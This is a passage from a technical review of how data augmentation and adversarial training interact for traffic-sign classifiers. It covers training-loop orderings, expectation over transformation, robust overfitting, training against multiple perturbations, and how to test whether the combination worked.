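| CIFAR10, random draws | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random draws | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

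On ImageNet, training with random draws barely improved worst-case accuracy, while training on the worst of ten draws (worst-of-10) raised it by 21 points. Sehwag and colleagues, however, found that a ResNet-18 trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet reached about the same clean and robust accuracy with one random draw as with worst-of-10, and that using one draw took a sixth of the computation.

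The choice of baseline explains part of the conflict. Sehwag and colleagues compared everything with networks trained without data augmentation, which makes any augmentation look good. The ordinary ImageNet network in the table had already trained on randomly cropped images. Engstrom and colleagues measured a worst-case accuracy of 16.52% for a network trained without the crops, and random draws doubled that. But the baseline can't explain the 20-point gap between random draws and worst-of-10 on ImageNet, since both of those networks had extra training.

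The strength of the attack is a more likely explanation. Sehwag and colleagues tested with the worst of 50 random draws from one kind of transformation at a time, while Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift. In the table, the gap between the two training methods on CIFAR10 is 1.4 points under one random draw and 10.3 points under the grid search. The gap was 5.5 points when Engstrom and colleagues searched rotations alone. A weaker attack therefore hides much of the difference between the methods, though perhaps not all of it, since the gap on ImageNet was still 14 points for rotations alone.

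The data also matter, though probably not only because of the number of classes, since CIFAR10 also has ten. For images with a natural upright orientation, as signs have, *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) reports that training on worst-case rotations improved worst-case accuracy but clearly lowered clean and average accuracy compared with random rotations. On photographs of birds, robustness improved only marginally.

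Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained CIFAR10 networks on blur, weather and digital damage simulated by a generative network, whose settings they chose either at random or by gradient search. Average accuracy on damaged images was nearly the same, at 90.5% with random settings and 90.3% with gradient search. The network trained with gradient search was 3.5 percentage points more accurate under a mild attack and 12.2 points more accurate under the strongest. They saw the same pattern when they varied the lighting in photographs of rooms and other scenes.

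These results suggest that one random draw is enough for a classifier that only has to handle the conditions it happens to meet. Worst-of-k is worth the extra computation when someone may choose the angle or lighting on purpose, and more so the more freely they can choose. Attacking the same pair of sign classifiers with both 50 draws and a full grid would test this directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

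Changing the loss function may improve robustness with less computation. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) added a term that encourages the network to respond similarly to an image and its transformed version. This cut the error under worst-case rotations and shifts on CIFAR10 by a fifth, without extra computation.

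### How far protection spreads between conditions

Sehwag and colleagues covered 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, random noise, blur, lighting and weather. They first trained a separate network for each transformation. On the ten-class subset, training with random rotations raised accuracy under worst-case rotation from 50% to 82.7%.

Training on one attack also protected fairly well against the others in its group. Training on rotation, for example, raised accuracy under the other geometric attacks by 21 points on the ten-class subset. On the full ImageNet data, the average gain under attacks from the same group that were not used in training ranged from 6 points for noise to 20 for lighting. The lighting group contains only brightness and gamma contrast, which are nearly the same operation.

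Training on one group of attacks gave almost no benefit against the others, with an average change in accuracy of +2.3 points on the subset and −0.25 on full ImageNet. Training on geometry, noise, blur or weather each lowered accuracy under lighting attacks on ImageNet by 2 to 6 points. If signs behave like these photographs, training a classifier on blurred and tilted signs would not help it recognize signs in low sun.

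Sehwag and colleagues trained a network on a mix of the 24 transformations. At every step, they applied one randomly chosen transformation, with one random setting, to each image. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under worst-case attack, averaged over all 24, from 21.4% to 50.0%. The network gained 28.2 points against blur and 38.1 against noise, slightly more than networks trained on a single transformation. Against geometric attacks it gained 21.0 points, compared with 27.8 for the single-transformation networks, so training on the mix gave up some protection against unusual viewing angles.

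Clean accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%, which supports the claim that mixing does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but only against a baseline trained without augmentation. The ordinary ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues, also a ResNet-50 but trained with random crops, reached 75.96%.

### AugMix and learned variation models

Snow and rain have no formula as simple as those for blur or rotation. One response is to give up imitating particular conditions and train on variety. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build each training image from three chains of one to three simple operations, such as a small rotation or a reduction in the number of colour tones. The program averages the three results with random weights and blends the average with the original:

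*x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + w₃ · x₃)*

If a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 120, 80 and 150 after the three chains, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 114. With *m* = 0.4 the final value is 108.4. Blending keeps the picture recognizable, while a long chain of operations could distort it too much. The method also uses a consistency loss, which penalizes the network when its probabilities differ between the original image and two versions blended this way.

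AugMix contains no blur, noise, brightness or contrast operations. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out so that they could test the network on conditions absent from training. With AugMix, the average error on CIFAR-10 images across 15 kinds of corruption fell from 28.4% to 12.4%. There is no reason to keep this restriction when training a sign classifier that is known to face blur and darkness.

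A learned variation model instead imitates one condition closely. It is a generative network *G(x, z)* that takes an image *x* and a short list of numbers *z*, called the code, and returns the same scene with the condition added. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train theirs on two sets of unlabelled images, for example signs in clear weather and signs in snow, which need not show the same signs. The network learns to separate what an image depicts from its conditions, and then to rebuild the image with different conditions. For GTSRB images of 64 by 64 pixels, the code has eight numbers, each between −1 and 1. Changing them might turn light snow into a blizzard, but no single number has a fixed meaning, such as an angle in degrees or a distance in pixels.

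Wong and Kolter instead use pairs, each showing one image before and after the change. Pairs are harder to collect than unpaired images, but only pairs make it possible to measure how closely the model reproduces a real altered image. Wong and Kolter also use them to find how far the code must range to cover the real changes, and they set the strength of their attacks accordingly.

A learned model can reproduce textures that nobody knows how to describe with a formula, such as streaks of rain, but its images are not guaranteed to be faithful. Robey and colleagues trained a model on photographs of house numbers and saved copies at different stages of training. The earliest copy produced noise and did not help the classifier, while later copies helped more and more. A trained model can be reused on another dataset, so one trained on German signs can alter images of signs from elsewhere.

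All three ways of choosing a setting can also be used to choose the code. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared them on CURE-TSR signs in snow and rain. Training took the longest with gradient search and the least time with random draws, but at the highest severity the difference between their results was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. The study measured average performance, on which random draws tend to do well. The learned models also beat AugMix, but the researchers had replaced AugMix's consistency loss with an ordinary one, so this did not test the full method.

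On GTSRB, the ranking of training methods depends on the condition being simulated. Robey and colleagues trained on dim signs and tested on bright ones, using a learned model of brightness to account for the difference. Ordinary training reached 40.3% accuracy, random draws 48.3%, worst-of-k 50.4% and gradient search 64.8%. When they went from low to high contrast instead, random draws reached 69.4%, worst-of-k 68.4% and gradient search 55.1%. Random draws and worst-of-k probably scored so similarly because the published pseudocode compares candidate codes by the total loss of a whole batch, not image by image. A batch of random codes that is bad for some signs will be mild for others.

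## What happens when both run in one training loop

A training program that uses both methods can transform an image and then attack it, attack it and then transform it, keep transformed and attacked images separate, or compute one attack that works across many transformed copies. These four procedures train the network on different images, even with the same limit on pixel changes and the same range of blur, lighting and angles.

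### Four training loops

As before, *T(x; s)* is the image *x* under a simulated driving condition with setting *s*, and *δ* is a pixel attack within the budget *ε*. *E* now averages over random settings as well as the training data.

In the first loop, the program augments the image and PGD attacks the result:

*min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f(T(x; s) + δ), y) ]*

```
for each image x with label y:
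    s  = random setting
    x1 = T(x; s)
    d  = PGD attack on x1
    train on x1 + d with label y
```

The GTSRB experiment of Chen and colleagues followed this order.

The reverse order attacks the original image and then transforms it:

*δ₀ = the δ that maximizes L(f(x + δ), y)*
*min over θ of E [ L(f(T(x + δ₀; s)), y) ]*

```
for each image x with label y:
    d = PGD attack on x
    s = random setting
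    train on T(x + d; s) with label y
```

The attack maximizes the loss on the original image, while the weight update minimizes the loss on the transformed one, so the two steps no longer form a true min-max problem.

A mixed batch contains transformed images and attacked images, but none that are both. If *a* is the share of transformed images, the objective is

*min over θ of E [ a · L(f(T(x; s)), y) + (1 − a) · max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]*

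```
for each image x with label y:
    with probability a:
        train on T(x; s) with label y, for a random s
    otherwise:
        train on x + (PGD attack on x) with label y
```

*Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, traces the practice of training on clean and adversarial examples together to Szegedy and colleagues. This mixing can also help on clean data when training data are scarce. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of particle-physics data, adding attacked inputs to a deliberately small training set improved performance on clean test data by about one percentage point.

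In a mixed batch, no sign is both blurred and attacked. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) combines the two by training on one simply augmented version of each image and several heavily augmented ones, attacking each version separately. The simple version keeps training close to the original data, which matters because a network of limited size has trouble learning from heavily augmented images under attack.

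The fourth loop uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for one attack that does well on average over many transformed copies:

*min over θ of E [ max over δ of (average over s of L(f(T(x + δ; s)), y)) ]*

```
for each image x with label y:
    d = random start within the budget
    for each attack step:
        draw settings s1 ... sn
        g = average gradient, with respect to d, of the loss on T(x + d; si)
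        d = clip(d + step size * sign(g))
    train on T(x + d; s1) ... T(x + d; sn) with label y
```

The right order depends on where the attacker intervenes. A sticker is already on the sign when darkness, distance and motion blur affect the picture, so the attack comes before the transformation and EOT is the closest match. Someone who tampers with the digital image does so after the camera has recorded those conditions, which corresponds to augmenting first. Attacking first and then applying a random transformation resembles the sticker case, but the attack is computed without accounting for the later conditions, which a competent attacker would plan for.

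### Why the order matters

Suppose PGD changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8. If the program then averages them in pairs to simulate a distant sign, the changes cancel. The network trains on a blurred but otherwise ordinary sign, and the computation used for the attack is wasted. A five-pixel motion blur over a longer run of the same alternating pattern would leave changes of only 1.6. Real attacks also contain broader patches of raised or lowered values, which survive blur better, so blurring would usually weaken an attack without removing it.

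Lighting changes applied after the attack can alter its size. If the attack raises a pixel from 120 to 128 and the program then halves all values to imitate dim light, the pixel ends at 64 instead of 60, so the change shrinks from 8 to 4. Adding a constant to every pixel leaves the attack at full size unless clipping reduces it. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 enlarges a change of 8 to 12. Gamma correction with *γ* = 2 turns the same change into about 12 for a pixel that starts at 192 and about 4 for one that starts at 64. With this order, the stated perturbation budget no longer describes the images that the network trains on.

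Augmenting first keeps the attack's budget exact, but makes the attack stronger relative to what remains of the sign. For example, a dark symbol might have a pixel value of 64 on a background of 192, a difference of 128. An attack with a budget of 8 can brighten the symbol and darken the background, reducing the difference by 16, or an eighth. If the program first halves the contrast, the values become 96 and 160, and the difference is 64. The same attack then removes a quarter of the difference, as an attack with a budget of 16 would on the original image.

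At a quarter of the original contrast, a budget of 8 is equivalent to 32 at full contrast, the level at which Wu and colleagues' small LISA network lost a third of its clean accuracy. The comparison is rough, because random augmentation would make only some of the training images this faint. Still, anyone who combines strong darkening with PGD should check that a person can still read the faintest images after the attack. The program could also reduce the budget in proportion to the contrast, but this would prepare the network less well for digital tampering with dark images.

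Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, tried augmenting CIFAR-10 images before and after the attack. They found augmenting first "significantly better", though they give no figures for the difference. They attribute this to later augmentation destroying the attack, mainly with methods that replace part of the picture, such as Cutout, which covers a square with a flat colour. A 16 by 16 square inside a 32 by 32 image would erase a quarter of the attacked pixels. Blur and darkening weaken an attack in other ways, so augmenting first is probably better for traffic signs too.

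*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) saves computation by starting each attack from the pixel changes found in the previous pass through the data. Because each pass may augment an image differently, the method applies the inverse transformation to the changes before storing them with the original image. This works for shifts and, apart from some interpolation error, for rotations. It would work less well for simulating distance by averaging blocks of pixels, which has no exact inverse.

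### One attack against many views

EOT was first used to attack classifiers, not to train them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers had dismissed physical attacks because small changes in the image could make them fail. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) responded by including such changes in the search for an attack. At every step, they drew new random transformations and followed the average gradient. They penalized the visible difference between the transformed original and the transformed attack instead of setting a fixed pixel budget.

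An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how EOT avoids the cancellation described above. If raising the first pixel of the sharp image by one unit adds 5 thousandths to the loss and raising the second subtracts 1 thousandth, PGD moves the pixels by +8 and −8. This adds 48 thousandths to the loss on the sharp image but nothing once blurring averages the pair. If the network responds to blurred values in the same way, raising either pixel by one unit adds 2 thousandths to the loss on the blurred image. The average gradients over both versions are then 3.5 and 0.5 thousandths per unit. Both are positive, so EOT moves both pixels by +8, which adds 32 thousandths to the loss on each version.

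Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shift, brightness and noise. The classifier returned the attacker's chosen label for 96.4% of the transformed images on average. They also printed a toy turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 of the photographs and as a turtle in two.

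Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack generally needs larger changes to the image to work under a wider range of conditions. In training, the limit on pixel changes is fixed, so a wide range makes the attack on each copy weaker. The range should match the conditions a camera would encounter. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which presents an attack on signs, samples rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, scaling of up to 10%, brightness changes of up to 20% and contrast changes of up to 10%. These ranges are much narrower than those often used for data augmentation.

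Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, were to their knowledge the first to put this kind of attack into a training loop. They used a fixed set of cropped copies instead of random draws. Their network processes every copy with the same weights and averages the answers, in both training and testing. They used nine crops of 20 by 20 pixels and a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and eight crops of 28 by 28 pixels and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

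| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain adversarial training | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| MNIST, separate attack on each crop | 98.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, one attack on all crops | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one attack on all crops | 87.9% | 54.4% |

On MNIST, attacking each crop separately, as the augment-then-attack loop does with fixed crops, gave almost no improvement over plain adversarial training, while a single attack on all the crops gave an improvement of 2.5 points. Yao and colleagues suspect that separate attacks pull the weights in conflicting directions, so learning to resist the attack on one crop may not help with another and may even hurt.

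A simpler explanation is that the joint attacks used in training matched the kind of attack used in the test, while the separate attacks did not. The finished network averages its outputs over all the crops, so the best attack on it targets all the crops jointly. A sign classifier that processes each picture only once might not benefit from training with joint attacks in the same way.

Yao and colleagues tested each cropped view alone after joint training, which partly checks whether the gain came from the training or from averaging at test time. On CIFAR-10, the single views scored between 52.6% and 54.1%, still above plain adversarial training, so most of the gain came from the training. On MNIST, the single views ranged from 88.7% to 95.3%, and the worst was well below plain adversarial training.

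The CIFAR-10 figures come from a weak attack with seven steps. With 20 steps, the jointly trained network's robust accuracy was 50.3%, still higher than the plain network's. Yao and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 47.3% for the plain network in another comparison, so the gain is uncertain by a couple of points.

Rotation helped only when it was mild. With four copies rotated by up to 4 degrees, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 54.4%, but rotations of up to 30 degrees had little effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that large rotations need a larger network. This is discouraging for signs, because oblique views and knocked poles can rotate the image by far more than 4 degrees. Yao and colleagues did not test blur, lighting or any sign images.

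Joint attacks also take much more computation. With eight copies and seven steps, each image needs 56 forward and backward passes for the attack and eight for the weight update, or 64 in total, compared with eight for plain adversarial training. This may be practical for 32 by 32 pixel signs, and drawing two or three random conditions at each step would reduce the number of passes.

### Robust overfitting

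Augmenting before the attack helps much more on CIFAR-10 than the MNIST result might suggest. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained adversarially without augmentation, robust accuracy was 42.27%. Padding each image by four pixels and randomly cropping it back to size, which shifts the picture slightly, raised this to 53.66%.

Much of the benefit comes from limiting robust overfitting, a problem named in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). As adversarial training continues, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but on test images it peaks and then falls. The fall usually begins soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment. Robust overfitting is more gradual than catastrophic overfitting and, unlike it, also occurs with multi-step PGD.

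Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. On photographs of house numbers, it fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. The house-number results are probably the better guide to traffic signs, since both tasks involve reading simple symbols in small photographs. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy but also overfitted.

The easiest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept a network with 53.1% robust accuracy, while the version that did best on the test set reached 53.3%. On GTSRB, the held-out images should come from separate tracks. Otherwise, the held-out set will contain signs the network has seen in neighbouring frames, and overfitting may go unnoticed.

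Rice and colleagues also tried augmentation in place of early stopping. The network trained with cutout finished at 51.2%, and the one trained with mixup, which blends two images and their labels, finished at 50.9%. Both ended below the early-stopped network, which had only the usual crops and flips. For a while, researchers took this to mean that further augmentation did little for adversarial training.

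Two later studies found ways to make augmentation useful. Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average for testing. On a large network, weight averaging gave 54.44% robust accuracy with random crops and 57.50% with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels.

Weight averaging works best when the averaged versions of the model are equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one CutMix run. Their robust accuracy was similar, but on 10,000 images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Augmentation kept the later versions from deteriorating, so averaging could make use of their different errors.

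CutMix is a poor choice for signs because the pasted piece can cover the digits of a speed limit. The house-number results support this concern. CutMix raised robust accuracy there by only half a point, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to each picture containing several digits.

In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) improved adversarial training without weight averaging by combining flips, varied crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 at its best point in training and at the end.

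| Data and augmentation | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flips and crops | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| CIFAR-10, varied augmentation | 50.74% | 49.99% |
| House numbers, basic augmentation | 47.48% | 40.86% |
| House numbers, varied augmentation | 54.56% | 54.09% |

The varied augmentation nearly eliminated overfitting on house numbers and raised the peak by seven points. Early stopping alone could not have raised the peak, since it can only recover it. For traffic signs, the recipe needs to treat mirroring differently, because a mirrored "turn left" arrow means "turn right".

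### Choosing augmentations for adversarial training

Li and Spratling explain the earlier failures through two properties of augmentation, hardness and diversity. They measure hardness by testing an adversarially trained network with and without the augmentation:

*hardness = robust accuracy on ordinary test images / robust accuracy on augmented test images*

An augmentation's hardness is a network's robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) on ordinary signs divided by its robust accuracy on augmented ones. If the network scores 50% on ordinary signs and 40% on blurred ones, the blur has a hardness of 1.25. Harder augmentation reduced robust overfitting, the gap between peak and final robust accuracy. It also raised robust accuracy up to a point, beyond which accuracy fell while the gap kept shrinking. A small gap can therefore mean that the network never learned the task well enough to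 overfit.

The point at which stronger augmentation starts to reduce robustness depends on the size of the network. AutoAugment, which applies strong colour and geometric changes chosen by automated search, raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 48.21% to 49.15%. On a much narrower network, it lowered the best figure from 45.11% to 42.62%. Many sign classifiers are small, so blur and darkening that suit a ResNet-18 may be too strong for them. *AROID* (2023), a method that learns a suitable augmentation for each image during training, is likewise based on the premise that the best augmentation hardness differs between models.

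Increasing the diversity of augmentations is safer than increasing their hardness. Li and Spratling applied one transformation to each image, drawn from a pool of up to ten that were about equally hard. Final robust accuracy rose with the size of the pool. A wide variety of mild simulated conditions is therefore a better starting point than one severe condition.

Results on other data agree. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) uses a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far more images than others, as in the LISA sign data. Of the single augmentations tested, only contrast improved robust accuracy. Three others clearly reduced it but were still useful as part of a larger pool of augmentations. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) repeats the comparison on images that record many wavelengths of light. Rotation was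 the only single augmentation that helped against attacks, and only slightly, but robust accuracy rose steadily as the pool grew from two types to eleven.

Rebuffi and colleagues also compared single augmentations, including several that resemble driving conditions. Brightness and contrast changes gave robust accuracy up to about one point above the median for all the augmentations, and rotation and shear were within a point of the median. The test used 1,024 images, so one point is about ten images, too few to rank these augmentations reliably. The larger losses are more convincing. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by five to seven points, and reducing the number of colour tones lowered it by four at the stronger setting. Rebuffi and colleagues think that augmentation for adversarial training should preserve fine local detail. Blur removes such detail, which is a reason to keep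 it mild, but they did not test blur.

*AugMax* (2021) gives a possible reason for combining varied and adversarial images. In an ordinarily trained network, the internal representations of AugMix images were more spread out within each class, while those of PGD images clustered near the boundaries between classes. The AugMax method is meant to produce both effects by searching for the most harmful way to mix random augmentations.

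Two studies from 2026 trace robust overfitting to the hardest training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest images in CIFAR-10 during training. After the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. Larger pixel budgets strengthened the pattern. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorizing the labels of images it could not learn in a way that generalized.

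*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests this by shuffling the labels of the images that the network cannot learn robustly. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those training images. Its robust accuracy on test images fell in the same way as with correct labels, so the correct labels of the difficult images had evidently taught it almost nothing useful. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did severe damage.

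This evidence suggests that augmentation could either reduce or increase memorization in sign training. Random augmentation changes an image each time it comes up, which makes it harder to memorize. But blurring and then attacking a sign that is already small and dark makes it even harder to classify, and too many such images could add to those the network can only memorize. Tracking robust accuracy separately on mild and severe conditions would show which effect dominates, but no one seems to have published such curves for signs. Explanations of robust overfitting also remain unsettled, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes the problem as part of a persistent challenge.

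### Average and worst-case training against several attacks

So far, the driving conditions have been random and only the pixel changes adversarial. An attacker might also choose the viewing angle. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare two strategies for training against several types of attack. For each image, the program computes one attack of each type. The average strategy trains on all of them and averages the losses, while the maximum strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss:

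*average: min over θ of E [ (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n ]*
*maximum: min over θ of E [ max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ) ]*

Here *Lᵢ* is the loss under the strongest attack found of type *i*. If a pixel attack on a stop sign gives a loss of 0.9 and a rotation gives 1.4, the average strategy uses 1.15 and the maximum strategy uses 1.4, ignoring the pixel attack for that image. The maximum strategy suits defending against an attacker who can choose either type. But if pixel attacks almost always cause the higher loss, the network will rarely train on rotated signs. The average strategy always includes every type. The same formulas could include an attack on the code of a learned variation model.

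Resisting one type of attack can require ignoring the evidence needed to resist another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for artificial data with two classes. In their data, one strong feature usually indicates the correct class, and many weak features each correlate slightly with it. Small changes to all the weak features can reverse their combined evidence, but cannot reverse the strong feature. A rotation or shift leaves the combined weak evidence intact, but can move the strong feature to any of *N* positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features.

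A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists pixel attacks but fails under rotation, while one that relies on the weak features resists rotation but fails under pixel attacks. Tramèr and Boneh show that the error averaged over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so for large *N* no classifier does much better than guessing. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, *N* is 49. The conflict is probably milder for real signs, because their large outlines and symbols remain visible under both kinds of change. The proof shows that the conflict can occur but doesn't establish how much accuracy a sign classifier would lose.

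On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy was moderate. Tramèr and Boneh used a pixel budget of 4/255, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. A network trained only on pixel attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between a pixel attack and a rotation with a shift. A network trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0% under that choice. The average strategy reached 65.2% and the maximum strategy 65.7%, both within six points of the 71.0% that would have been possible without any conflict.

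Both networks classified all their training images correctly under attack, which suggests that they were memorizing more. Computation also grows in proportion to the number of attack types. Training separately against pixel changes, rotation, blur and darkness would take about four times as much computation as training against just one, if the searches were equally long.

Neither strategy trains on an image that has been both rotated and attacked. Tramèr and Boneh tested such combinations by splitting one allowance between rotation and pixel changes, for example half the rotation range and half the pixel budget. The maximum-strategy network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and a similar network's fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the damage from pixel attacks and rotations accumulates. The augment-then-attack loop does train on such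 combinations, and choosing the worst of several random angles before running PGD would bring it closer to this combined attack. Tramèr and Boneh did not train a network that way, so their results don't show how much of the lost accuracy it would recover.

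## How to test whether the combination worked

If a classifier trained with both methods beats an ordinary one, the improvement may come from augmentation, from adversarial training or from the two together. Telling these apart requires training four networks of the same design: one with neither method, one with augmentation alone, one with adversarial training alone and one with both.

### Four versions of one classifier

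If *A* is each network's accuracy on the same test, the interaction between the two methods is

*interaction = A(both) − A(augmentation alone) − A(adversarial training alone) + A(neither)*

An interaction of zero means that the combination's effect equals the sum of the separate effects. A positive interaction means that it is larger than the sum, and a negative one means that it is smaller. The numbers in the table are invented.

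| Training (invented example) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.5% | 20% |
| Augmentation alone | 99.0% | 26% |
| Adversarial training alone | 97.5% | 75% |
| Both | 97.2% | 84% |

Augmentation alone adds 6 points of robust accuracy and adversarial training alone adds 55. If these gains simply added, the combined network would score 81%. It scores 84%, so the interaction is 3 points. For clean accuracy, the interaction is 97.2 − 99.0 − 97.5 + 98.5 = −0.8 points.

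A negative interaction alone does not justify dropping one of the methods. If the combined network had a robust accuracy of 79%, the interaction would be −2 points, but that network would still be the most robust of the four. Accuracies near 100% can also force the interaction below zero. If the ordinary network correctly classifies 90% of mildly blurred signs and each method alone raises this to 97%, adding the two gains predicts 104%, which is impossible. A harder test avoids this problem by keeping accuracies further below 100%.

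All four networks should be tested on ordinary signs, signs in simulated driving conditions, attacked signs, and attacked signs in those conditions. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on GTSRB, has a useful list of changes to test, including rotation, shear, blur, brightness, contrast and hue.

The augmented and unaugmented networks also need comparable training. Chen and colleagues' augmentation expanded the training set from 34,799 images to 430,000, with 10,000 in each of the 43 classes. An unaugmented network that made the same number of passes through the original images would get only about a twelfth as many weight updates, and its classes would be uneven in size. A fair comparison would train it on repeated copies of the originals, with the same class sizes and number of updates as the augmented network.

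### The closest published experiments

No published GTSRB study appears to include all four networks. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they augmented the data for every network, so they tested only augmentation by itself and both methods together. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) uses the same kind of augmentation with seven-step PGD training, and it doesn't describe a network trained without augmentation either.

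Other sign studies leave similar gaps. Robey and colleagues trained CURE-TSR classifiers with and without PGD, but gave both labelled images from severity 2 of the condition they were testing. Aung and colleagues added rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of signs from the rarer classes, and tested adversarial training only together with distillation. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* compares blur and noise augmentation with ordinary training, but leaves out adversarial training. Most of these researchers used augmentation to prepare their data and did not set out to measure its effect.

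On CIFAR-10, random crops raised the robust accuracy of Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 42.27% to 53.66%. Ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks usually have a robust accuracy close to 0%, with or without augmentation, so the interaction was probably about 11 points. The same reasoning doesn't work for GTSRB, because Chen and colleagues' augmented network scored 21.05% without adversarial training, and an unaugmented one might score much less or about the same.

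### How much accuracy varies by chance

The standard error of an accuracy *p*, measured on *n* independent images, is

*standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )*

At 98% accuracy on GTSRB's 12,630 test images, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.12 points. The interaction combines four accuracies, so its standard error is about twice as large, or 0.25 points. An interaction of half a point in clean accuracy would therefore be barely distinguishable from zero. Robust accuracies are less precise because they are further from 100%. In the invented example, the interaction of 3 points has a standard error of 0.73 points.

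The formula probably understates the standard error on GTSRB because the test images are not independent. Each physical sign contributes a track of 30 images, all in either the training set or the test set, so the 12,630 test images evidently show about 421 signs. If a network always got all 30 images of a sign right or all 30 wrong, the standard error at 98% accuracy would be 0.68 points, compared with 0.12 from the formula. The true value lies between the two. It is hard to estimate more precisely because the test images are not grouped into tracks, as *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017) notes.

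All four networks are tested on the same images, so comparing their results image by image is more informative than comparing overall accuracies. In Wu and colleagues' pixel-budget experiment on LISA, clean accuracies of 99.13% and 98.69% on 1,148 images correspond to 10 and 15 errors. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the better network corrected five of the other's errors and made no new ones. Even then, if the two networks were equally accurate, all five differences would favor the same network about 6% of the time by chance.

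Physical tests are usually much smaller. In Wu and colleagues' set of 40 stop signs, each sign changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A classifier with a true error rate of about 7% would still have a 5% chance of reading all 40 correctly, so a perfect score does not rule out an error rate that high.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that LAMDA, a method that trains networks to match written descriptions of signs, increased correct answers from 6 to 12 out of 16. The 16 answers come from four network designs, each tested on the same four photographs of a single speed limit sign with stickers. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about other signs.

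Results also vary between training runs because each run uses different random initial weights, image order, augmentation settings and PGD starting points. Testing on more images does not remove this variation. Suppose that robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run of each network, the interaction would have a standard deviation of 2 points from this source alone, enough to cast doubt on the 3-point interaction in the invented example. Five runs of each network would reduce it to 0.9 points and require 20 training runs in total, which is practical for small sign images.

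### Frames of the same sign in training and validation

Researchers use validation images to choose the learning rate, the strength of augmentation and when to stop training. Choosing these images at random works badly for GTSRB, because each track contains 30 frames of the same sign, many of them almost identical. A random 10% split puts about three frames from each track in the validation set and leaves about 27 in the training set. The network can then score well on validation images by remembering particular signs, including their scratches and backgrounds.

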